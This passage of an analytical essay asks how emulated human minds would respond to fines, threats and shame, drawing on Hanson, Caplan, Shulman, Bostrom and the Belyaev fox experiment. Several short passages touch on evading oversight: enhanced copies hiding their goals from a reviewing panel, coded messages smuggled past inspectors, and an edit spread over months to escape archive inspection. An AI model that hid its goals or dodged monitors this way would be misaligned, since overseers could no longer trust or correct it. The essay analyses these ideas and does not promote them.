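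(chance of punishment if lazy − chance of punishment if hard-working) × *f* > *e*.

With *e* = 10 and chances of 90% and 10%, any penalty above 12.5 is enough. If bad weather moves the chances to 55% and 45%, the penalty has to be above 100, and the boss punishes hard-working rowers almost half the time.

Hanson accepts that a large clan of copies would reveal a worker's general ability. But copies would differ in training and experience, and much of the useful information in modern jobs is about local conditions that only the worker can see. A manager could not learn from tests on a few dozen copies whether a negotiator had overlooked a better deal this morning. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to detect, and the threat of pain can make it harder to think clearly.

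Caplan's test would be better if the employer stored a copy of a worker just before a task, then had the copy do the same task with the same information. If the copy did much better, the worker had probably been lazy. This might work for a written report, although the employer would pay for it twice. It would work badly for a negotiation because the other side would not repeat the conversation. The test would also fail if the worker and the copy were equally lazy.

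The few dozen copies in Caplan's original test have a reason to hold back, since their results would set the quota for the rest of the clan. The more they cared about the clan, the less the employer could trust the results. But a collective fine works only if copies care about their clan, so an employer would find it hard to have both an informative test and an effective collective penalty. Threatening the test copies' lives might make them do their best, but the employer would have trouble telling whether it had.

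Speed makes supervision even harder. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's later post, calculated that ordinary emulated workers would experience three or four years between daily checks by a human owner. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Faster emulations could supervise them, but Hanson says that with layers of bosses, it is hard to give the lower bosses good incentives if the higher ones can't see well what is happening.

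One reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggested a way to make threats effective without punishing every emulation. An employer could raise one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, copy it, and threaten the copies without intending to punish them. The copies would remember the original's punishments as their own. But if they could learn as people do, they might eventually notice that nobody carried out the threats.

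Hanson has the better argument about complex work, although neither man has direct evidence about workers who can be copied. The Soviet nuclear programme is a single case, and its scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. Threats could still deter theft even if they were a poor way to get good work, because a court only has to establish that someone took the money. An employer who relied on pain would also give workers a motive for sabotage, which might be among their hardest offences to detect.

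## Selection among emulated people

Employers who found it expensive to motivate workers with threats could instead copy people who work without being threatened. A few people would then have millions of copies and most would have none. Even if every copy responded to sanctions as the original person did, whoever chose which people to copy would influence how well laws worked.

### A thousand clans

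Hanson forecasts that most wages in an emulation economy will go to the 1,000 most productive clans. An employer who can cheaply copy the best accountant has little reason to hire the second best. Copying also pushes wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware. At such wages, even a modest advantage lets one clan outbid the others for hardware. Hanson compares the winners to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state.

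In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson spoke of "the few hundred most productive humans", but that number is a guess. His book briefly considers worlds in which laws restrict copying or many more clans stay in business.

Selection would begin before emulations competed for jobs. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers. Someone who volunteers at that point for a scan that destroys the brain probably has an unusual attitude to death.

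Competition for work would then select for a similar attitude. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, so a clan that refused to make them would struggle to compete. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he expects most members of the top clans to be comfortable with making copies that soon end. Employers would unintentionally undermine the courts by filling the world with people who hardly fear the threat of deletion.

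### How far selection could shift a trait

Employers who select emulations for productivity could also change the population's sensitivity to fines or shame by accident, if that sensitivity correlates with productivity.

Suppose a million people apply to be copied, their productivity follows a bell curve, and employers choose the best 1,000. The lowest-ranked person chosen is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the mean of the whole group is about 3.4 above. (A standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

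Let *r* be the correlation between productivity and sensitivity to sanctions. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. If the relationship is a straight line, the chosen group's mean sensitivity differs from the human average by

*r* × 3.4

standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 shifts it by about 1, and a correlation of 0.1 by about a third. If *r* is positive, the emulations are more sensitive than people are today, and if it is negative they are less so.

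The consequences for enforcement could be large. In the earlier example, a threat to name expenses cheats cut cheating by 20 percentage points among sensitive employees and by 2 among the rest. For this illustration, anyone above the human average counts as sensitive.

| Correlation | Shift in mean sensitivity | Share who are sensitive | Cut in cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.3 | +1.0 | 85% | 17.3 points |
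| +0.1 | +0.3 | 63% | 13.3 points |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 11.0 points |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 37% | 8.7 points |
| −0.3 | −1.0 | 15% | 4.7 points |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 matters here because the selection is so extreme. Productivity would account for only 9% of the variation in sensitivity, and a manager in an ordinary office might never notice the connection.

Even stricter selection would add little to the shift in sensitivity. If the best 10 of the million did all the work, their mean productivity would be about 4.5 standard deviations above average, and a correlation of 0.3 would shift mean sensitivity by 1.3 standard deviations instead of 1. But luck would matter more, because the mean sensitivity of ten people typically differs from the predicted value by about 0.3 standard deviations. Two or three unusually shameless templates could therefore noticeably change how a whole economy responded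 to exposure.

The calculation is least reliable at the extreme, where real abilities may not follow a bell curve, and a correlation measured among ordinary workers may not hold among the best thousand.

### Whether productive people are more sensitive

The evidence on whether selection would favor people who are more or less sensitive to punishment and social sanction is indirect and mixed. Hanson draws on research about productivity at work to predict that successful emulations will be conscientious, agreeable and religious, among other things, and not neurotic. Conscientious and agreeable people probably care more than most about rules and what others think of them. Neurotic people worry more, so selecting against neuroticism would probably reduce the fear of punishment.

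Hanson also expects emulations to be more law-abiding than people are today, but "more defiant of rules and authority when young". Most would be at least 50 in subjective time, and he expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes.

A single measure of sensitivity could hide changes in opposite directions. The chosen thousand might feel more shame in front of colleagues but fear prison less, in which case lawmakers should rely more on publicity and less on long sentences. To find out, researchers would have to measure productivity, fear and shame in the same people, and include enough outstanding workers to see whether the pattern holds among them.

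Sanctions would also affect which emulated people were copied. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for their members, so a clan whose members often got caught would lose money and contracts, and soon have fewer copies. This would favour clans that obeyed the law, but also clans that hid their offences well, and no one could use crime statistics to tell them apart.

### The dispute over docility

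Caplan thinks employers would select for obedience directly. In a June 2016 post on Econlib, he asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. He noted that Hanson often predicts emulations' behavior from typical human behavior but also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans.

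Caplan (2016) developed the argument in July. He expected that humans would at first control which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, he argued, so neither morality nor law would stop owners from choosing docile workers. He compared the result to farm animals "bred for docility" and saw little reason to fear an organised rebellion. In a reply that Hanson added to the Overcoming Bias post *My Caplan Turing Test*, Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Slave-owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and he thinks choosing the right brain would be quicker.

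Caplan once checked a sample of quotations from Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted twelve real disagreements and attributed half of them to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. As Hanson summarises this view, emulations would never argue with one another, and only disappointing their masters would upset them.

Hanson replied that he and Caplan both expect competition to favour the most productive workers, so the best evidence is the most productive people alive today or in history. Those he knows are "not remotely 'robot-like'". None of the dozens of articles he had used on what correlates with productivity claimed that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan to name some workers who fitted the description, or to cite research. He also argued that docility is a drawback in workers who must be creative,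 take the initiative or persuade others. He thought employers would prioritise it only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and in that case free workers would have a big advantage over slaves.

If docility is unrelated to productivity and employers weight the two equally, the thousand people chosen from the million candidates average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on each. If employers select only for productivity, the chosen thousand average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on it. A firm that also selected for docility would therefore give up one standard deviation of productivity, and could survive only if its rivals lost about as much productivity to disobedience.

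Hanson is probably right about complex jobs in a competitive market. Caplan's prediction is more plausible for the earliest emulations, when a few owners or officials might make all the selections and could put control first. Hanson allows that people who enjoy dominating others might force emulations to be docile even if that made them less productive. Safety is another motive for selecting docile people. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends that the first person uploaded be passive and averse to conflict. But it also recommends someone driven by achievement and self-direction, and each added requirement makes it harder to select strongly for any one trait.

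Docile workers would not necessarily obey the law. If only an employer's disappointment upset a worker, the worker might falsify accounts when told to, and a court's threat of a fine would have to outweigh the employer's disapproval to prevent it. A government would do better to punish the employer. It would also learn little from a low crime rate, because workers who had never been ordered to commit a crime would have the same clean record as workers who would refuse.

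### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicts that selection will favor emulations that are loyal to other copies. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He thinks such groups would have several advantages over emulations that care mainly about themselves.

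People work much better at some times than at others. A superorganism could save a member's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. But emulations that feared deletion would try to escape.

A superorganism could also improve its members by teaching thousands or millions of copies with different methods, keeping those that performed best as the starting point for the next round, and deleting the others.

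The third advantage is trust. The group could put a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect its software while it reacted. Every copy of that saved state would start with the same loyalties. The copies' values might still drift as they had different experiences, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies. Shulman suggests that a government could staff a whole army, bureaucracy or police force in this way.

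He doesn't think the necessary attitudes are rare. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who regarded deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, and could train itself accordingly before copying.

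Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that shared values take a lot of effort to achieve. Successful organisations often enforce loyalty within a team or a firm, but achieve much less of it across a nation. People who share values can still coordinate badly. A group that keeps returning to one saved state also loses what its members learn. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, but those improvements may be impossible to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

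Hanson also pointed out that evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. If people could be more loyal without losing anything else, they probably would be already, so making them more loyal might reduce some other quality, such as mental agility.

He thinks property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived under harsher terms, starving if their land produced too little. Such contracts would select somewhat for people who accept the terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would require.

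Ordinary fines should work on Hanson's emulations, because they own things and can lose them. Shulman's would be hard even to teach through penalties. If a copy learned from a penalty, the lesson would be lost when the group replaced that copy with one saved before the penalty. The group could keep it by saving a new state afterward, but would do so only if it wanted its members to learn the lesson.

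Hanson's objections to superorganisms the size of a country are stronger than his objections to smaller groups. He accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it easier to share values. He also expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. A few thousand copies who trusted each other that much might be enough to cause problems for a court.

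### Loyalty to the clan and penalties from outside

Suppose a theft would bring a clan 100, and the copy that carries it out has a 0.5 chance of being convicted and deleted. A copy that cares only about itself would gain nothing and might be deleted, so it refuses. A completely loyal copy considers only the clan's gains and losses. If replacing the copy costs the clan 1, the expected loss is 0.5 against a gain of 100, so the copy steals.

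A fine of 300 on the clan would stop the loyal copy, because with a 0.5 chance of conviction the expected loss would be 150. But loyalty also makes convictions harder to get. If the members refuse to testify against one another, as gang members often do, and the chance of conviction falls to 0.2, the expected fine is only 60 and the theft is profitable again.

In an extreme example from Shulman, two powers have weapons that would let either one destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death is a powerful deterrent for people who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than the everyday deletion of its members, provided that it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace them. An enemy could deter the superorganism only by threatening something it could not replace.

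Clan loyalty might also weaken shame. A thief whose clan admires the theft may not care much about the contempt of strangers. Hanson's forecasts give one reason to doubt this would be common. He expects emulations to feel so secure in their clans that they put more effort into belonging to a particular job and team. He also expects social settings to include only one member of each clan, to avoid awkwardness. If so, an emulation's everyday colleagues would nearly all come from other clans, and their disapproval could still hurt.

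Clans would probably test their members' loyalty with staged temptations, and Hanson thinks emulations in unusual situations would suspect a test and behave especially loyally. This would help a government only if the emulation thought the government was running the test. If a copy had a chance to steal for its clan and suspected that the clan was watching, it would have a reason to steal.

Shulman suggests a form of enforcement that does not depend on frightening individuals. Rival superorganisms could set up inspection teams with members from each. Any inspector could report a violation, but the teams could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could smuggle out secrets in code. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would erase whatever else they had seen. Such teams would raise the chance of discovery, which would matter even to a group that did not mind losing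 members, as long as the penalty harmed something the group cared about.

### Selection against fear in foxes

The best-known experiment on selecting animals for their reaction to people began in Siberia in 1959. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Each month, an experimenter offered every pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At maturity, foxes that fled or bit received the lowest score for tameness. Only the tamest became parents, in later years about 4% to 5% of males and 20% of females. The researchers gave the foxes no training and only limited contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

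By the sixth generation, a few foxes were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the share of elite foxes in that generation and in 2017, and Trut gives the other shares.

| Generation | Elite foxes |
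| --- | --- |
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (1999) | 70–80% |
| 2017 | about 70% |

Fear changed along with friendliness. Ordinary fox pups first show fear at six weeks of age, while pups from the tame line show it at nine weeks or later. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that by generation 15, the tame foxes' stress hormones had fallen to about half the level in wild foxes. Researchers in Finland later compared descendants of a tame line with ordinary farm foxes. The tame foxes had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood both before and after being caught and restrained (*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*). Crosses between the two lines had intermediate results, as one would expect if the difference was partly genetic. Each group had only 8 to 19 foxes.

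*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) shows that the foxes in the experiment descended from stock that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred in captivity since the 1880s. This contradicts Dugatkin's account, in which the experiment started from what amounted to a population of wild foxes. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and DNA from 24 foxes in the experiment traced entirely to Canadian animals. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly. Lord and colleagues found no record that farmers had deliberately bred them for friendliness, but experts at the time believed that docile foxes had more young.

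Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the popular claim that selecting for tameness alone produced floppy ears, curly tails and spotted coats. They accept that the foxes' behaviour changed, and call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics, but they attribute the speed of the change to variation already present among the founders. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the founders reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression, while a few were calmer and more curious. When Belyaev tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred, and he gave it up. Lord and colleagues add that in such a small population, chance alone could make some genes much more common.

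This criticism makes the foxes a worse model of how wolves became dogs but a better model of selection among emulations, because employers, like Belyaev, would start from a population that already contained some very calm individuals and would only have to choose them. The foxes are weaker evidence about sanctions, because a fox that does not fear a human hand still fears other things. Belyaev also selected for tameness itself, whereas employers would select mainly for good work.

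### Copying and breeding

Breeding passes on only part of what the breeder selects. Trut's group found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people. A rough rule in genetics is that the change in one generation equals

(share of the variation due to genes) × (how far the chosen parents are from average).

Fox parents chosen as strictly as Trut describes would be about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than average. Their pups would inherit about 35% of that difference, making them about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than average. A copy of a person inherits all of the original's difference, so employers who copied only the calmest 1,000 of a million people would get a population 3.4 standard deviations calmer than average in a single step. Foxes would need between five and six generations to change that much.

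Copying a person, unlike breeding foxes, also passes on what the original has learned. A copied lawyer keeps her legal knowledge, her grudges and her loyalty to an old employer.

However, copying by itself creates no new variation. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so a pup can be tamer than either parent, and breeders can go on selecting for decades. Employers who had copied the calmest person in the world could get no further by copying her again. They also could not cross a brilliant but reckless engineer with a cautious one, so to get the brilliance they would have to accept the recklessness. Selection among people would therefore cause a large shift early on and then mostly stop, unless somebody scanned new people or altered the emulations directly.

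Experience would add some variation, because copies that live apart come to differ, and copies made from them keep the differences. Shulman's educational experiments would exploit this. Suppose a thousand copies of one person are trained differently and end up varying a tenth as much as people do in their fear of punishment. Choosing the least fearful copy would shift the clan by about a third of a human standard deviation, and the clan could then repeat the experiment. It is unknown whether each round would work as well as the one before, since a person's upbringing may limit how much later training can change them.

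A small number of clans would at least make the population easier to study. A government could test a fine on a few copies from each of the 1,000 clans and weight each clan's result by its size, using Pearl and Bareinboim's formula. It would need all 1,000 results, because copies of one person can reveal very little about anybody else. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* makes a similar point about medicine. Research in a world of clones would be cheap and easy, but scientists might find a cure for cancer that worked only in clones of that one person.

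## Editing, ageing and the speed of change

Editing an emulation could change its responses more than selection alone could. Emulations could also change without anyone intending it, because they keep learning and may run for centuries of subjective time. An emulation that at first responded to sanctions just as its template did might respond differently a year later.

### Digital drugs

In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposed adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Real drugs shift people's motives to a limited extent, but they reach many kinds of cell at once. Programmers could change the simulated effect of serotonin in only one brain region. They could also make the change in only one of two identical copies and put both in the same situation. Any consistent difference in behaviour would come from the change.

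Making emulations more intelligent might corrupt their motives, and Bostrom suggested a similar precaution against this. A few copies would receive each enhancement first, and a panel of unenhanced copies would study them before the rest received it. But the panel would have checked its tests only on less capable minds, and the enhanced copies might hide their goals while it watched.

Small flaws could also build up. Suppose each enhancement cuts an emulation's sensitivity to shame by 1%, too little to notice. After 50 enhancements, about 61% of the original sensitivity would be left (0.99^50), but a panel of emulations that were always one enhancement behind would never see more than a 1% change. Bostrom therefore wanted some of the original, unmodified copies to keep reviewing all the later ones.

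The researcher Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, doubted that digital drugs could be precise enough. People who design AI from scratch worry about subtle errors in its values, such as a slightly wrong idea of human happiness, and Grace questioned whether a drug could correct such an error. She thought that researchers who could make such a drug would probably understand values well enough to have nearly solved the whole problem.

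Her doubt matters less for fear and shame, because an owner who only wants a less frightened worker can use a crude method. Some patients have lost much of their fear or embarrassment to disease and can still hold a conversation. An owner would need a more precise method to make a worker ashamed of missing a deadline but not of cheating customers, since a drug that dulled one kind of shame would probably dull the other.

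### How far anyone could edit a brain

Hanson assumes that emulations will allow only a limited set of tweaks because he thinks brains are tangled. In a June 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software available only in machine-readable form. He argued that even with dozens of such programs to study, a programmer would struggle to write a general one that did the same jobs. His correspondent, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that the analogy was tricky and that emulations would not be much like today's software. A 2016 review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor described his assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as among the most uncertain in the book.

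Critics object that anyone who could emulate a brain could experiment on it without understanding it, by changing settings at random, keeping the copies that improved, and repeating the process. The usual answer is that random changes to something so complicated nearly always do harm. The critics reply that some people function well after surgeons remove half of their brain. But this is weak evidence that brains would tolerate editing, because animal brains have always had to cope with injury and old age, and never with a doubling of one hormone while the others stayed the same.

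Trial and error could be very fast, though. Suppose only one random change in 10,000 dulls fear without doing other damage. A company with 1,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed could test 10,000 changes for a subjective day each in about 14 minutes. Testing each for a subjective year, to catch slow side effects, would take less than four days. The main obstacle would be cost. Hanson expects the price of hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed, so the hardware for these tests would cost about as much as the hardware for a million emulations running at human speed.

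Hanson could be right about intelligence but wrong about fear and shame. Making an engineer cleverer requires improving one part of her mind while everything else keeps working with it, whereas making her less ashamed may only require disabling something. Hanson's limited set of tweaks is also not small, since his wage forecast supposes that 1,000 useful ones are available.

### Who would want which edit

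An owner might strengthen an emulation's loyalty to the owner, or its fear of the owner, and weaken its fear of the courts. Whether an owner did so would depend on who was liable for the emulation's crimes. If the law fined owners for thefts by their emulations, an owner would have a reason not to weaken an emulation's fear of the courts.

Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to protect their goals, so an emulation that wants to stay honest, and thinks shame keeps it honest, would refuse an edit that dulled its shame. Another emulation might see shame only as a pain and readily remove it.

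The option of editing out shame could weaken deterrence even before anyone uses it. Suppose an emulation would gain 40 from a theft, with a 0.5 chance of discovery. Discovery would cost it 50 in wages and bring shame as bad as losing 100. The expected loss is 75, so the emulation would not steal. If it could pay 10 after being caught to have the shame removed, discovery would cost only 60. The expected loss would then be 30, and the emulation would steal.

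Editing could also make an emulation more trustworthy. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if partners doubt that it will keep its word. It might therefore make keeping its commitments a goal in itself and let others verify the change. An emulation applying to be a cashier, unlike a job applicant today, could strengthen its own shame about theft and show the employer the result.

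A state might require edits that increase or reduce fear. It could offer offenders a stronger fear of punishment instead of prison, forbid everyone else to weaken theirs, and make its soldiers less afraid of death. Bostrom's book describes a more extreme form of control in a society of software, where each supervisor watches two subordinates, reads their thoughts, alters their emotions, and can pause, delete or restore them. Every two supervisors have their own supervisor, and so on up the hierarchy. A thousand workers would need about 500 + 250 + 125 + …, or nearly 1,000, supervisors. A government willing to run such a system would have little need of deterrence, and evidence about how humans respond to fines would hardly help it.

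### The ethics of editing for safety

The stated purpose of many of these edits would be safety. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that making an emulation safe could involve treating it very badly. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not modelled on any one person.

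When Emma has an unwelcome thought, the company's software repeatedly makes her stressed, anxious or afraid until she stops having it. The engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. They erase her memory after bad choices, and eventually make her averse to reflecting on her own values. One stage fits about 10 million subjective years into just under two calendar years, which would be possible with roughly 5,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed.

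Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story, including brainwashing, deception and the infliction of suffering. Another is stunting, because the company impairs abilities such as those to seek power and change her own values, and doesn't do so for her benefit. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all this, or claim that emulations can't be made safe ethically.

Bradley and Saad consider several defences. The company might give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. But someone who punches a colleague can't excuse it by having supported her pay rise, and a happy copy does nothing for one that the engineers deleted. The company might also say that less ethical rivals would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they feared.

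They also argue that Emma can't give valid consent. She can't agree in advance to the process that makes her able to agree to anything, and any later consent would be a product of that process. Her consent also couldn't be informed, because the safety tests depend on deceiving her.

Advance consent is less of a problem for an emulation of a particular person, who could agree before the scan to a specified edit, such as a fixed reduction in aggression. Agreeing to whatever the owner later wanted would be harder to defend, and Bradley and Saad note that someone who consents at one point might not consent after their mind has changed drastically.

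Ethical limits on editing would help keep emulations similar to the people whom criminologists have studied. Emma, after millions of years of training through fear, would be a poor match for any of them. But Bostrom warned that the same limits could slow research on motives, so that emulations became far more intelligent before anyone had properly tested their goals. The limits could also allow less scrupulous teams to take the lead.

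### Changes nobody planned

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how long institutions could preserve their values, lists four causes of change in people's values: bodily conditions such as hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An emulation with a well-run simulated body need never go hungry, but the other three causes could still affect it. Error-correcting software can keep stored data intact for a very long time, but the report points out that it doesn't prevent changes that come from ordinary learning. If an emulation decided after decades of thought that the courts were unjust, error correction wouldn't reverse that change, because no data would have been corrupted.

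Social pressure could change what an emulation is ashamed of without weakening its capacity for shame. Hanson expects many teams of emulations to start work together, socialise mostly among themselves, and end or retire together. He also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. In the surveys by Sznycer and colleagues, people's shame closely matched the opinions of their own community. After a century in an office where everyone padded their expenses, an emulation might feel no shame about doing the same and a lot of shame about reporting it. It would still be embarrassed by a video of itself singing, so a test of embarrassment would not detect the change.

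Speed would isolate emulations from biological people. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait nearly 17 subjective hours for an answer that took a person one minute. Nearly all its company would have to come from other fast emulations, and one that worked alone might go subjective decades without any. Some prisoners have spent years in isolation, but none has spent a century, so human evidence can't show how that would affect an emulation's shame or loyalty.

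Enhancement adds a risk that people have never faced. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* warns that an emulation trying to make itself more intelligent could accidentally damage its own values. Even if it avoided that, it might become so capable that power corrupted it. The essay nevertheless says that safeguards could probably make the process work.

Emulations might become harder to change as they age. Hanson argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few subjective centuries emulations can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's hardware doesn't age, but her performance drops sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset.

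Inflexibility would affect some responses more than others. A very old emulation might keep its lifelong dread of prison but learn little from a new kind of fine. Its early loyalties might become almost unbreakable. If a government changed its laws, its oldest citizens could then be the hardest to influence, even if they committed few crimes.

All of this extrapolates from much shorter lives. The oldest person on record lived to 122. An emulation of a 50-year-old, running at 1,000 times human speed, would pass that age after 26 days and reach 300 subjective years of running time in less than four months.

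### A thousand years in one year

Hanson expects the typical emulation to run at about that speed, so that one calendar year holds 1,000 subjective years. Even a very slow loss of fear or shame could therefore matter to lawmakers. Nobody knows how fast the loss would be. As an invented example, suppose that an emulation has a 0.1% chance of losing its sensitivity to shame in each subjective year, whatever its age, and never recovers it. The share that still have it is then

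0.999^(speed × calendar years),

where speed is measured relative to a human brain. At 1,000 times human speed, 0.999^1,000 = 0.37, so about 37% keep it after one calendar year.

| Speed | After one calendar year | After ten calendar years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | less than 0.01% |

A speed limit would give slower institutions more time to notice and respond to changes in an emulation's character, but it would not make that character more stable per subjective year.

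Human lives give only a rough check on the invented rate. At 0.1% a year, about 6% of people would lose their sensitivity to shame over 60 years of adult life, which researchers could easily miss. At 0.01% a year, only 0.6% would lose it. At 1% a year, 45% would, and somebody would surely have noticed. Human evidence therefore makes the highest rate implausible but can hardly distinguish the other two. Over 1,000 subjective years, 90% of emulations would keep their sensitivity at the lowest rate, 37% at the middle one, and almost none at the highest. The real rate might also rise or fall with age, and copies with similar experiences might all lose their sensitivity at about the same time.

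If the owner reset every emulation to its original state every ten subjective years, the share that kept the response would never fall below 99%. But Forethought notes that constantly reset systems can't do competent work, and that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. It suggests that less experienced copies could supervise and retest more experienced ones. If a test every 100 subjective years found and repaired every loss, the share would stay above 90%. At 1,000 times human speed, that would be a test about every five weeks.

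Retirement could have a similar effect. Suppose emulations retire after 200 subjective years and fresh copies of the originals replace them. With workers spread evenly across ages, about 91% would still have the response at any time. If employers instead copied the retiring workers to keep their skills, the losses would carry over, and only 37% of the workforce would still have the response after a calendar year.

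The effect of a ban on editing depends on how much of the loss comes from editing. Suppose deliberate edits account for 0.08 of the 0.1 percentage points lost each subjective year, and experience for the other 0.02. A ban that everyone obeyed would raise the share of emulations that keep the response for 1,000 subjective years from 37% to 82%. A ban that stopped only half the edits would raise it to 55%. The law would also need an exception for repairs, or nobody could restore a response lost through experience.

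Inspectors might be able to detect illegal edits by comparing successive archive copies of an emulation and looking for changes too sudden to be the result of learning. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes. A careful editor could avoid a sudden change by spreading the edit over three subjective months, which would take a little over two hours at 1,000 times human speed.
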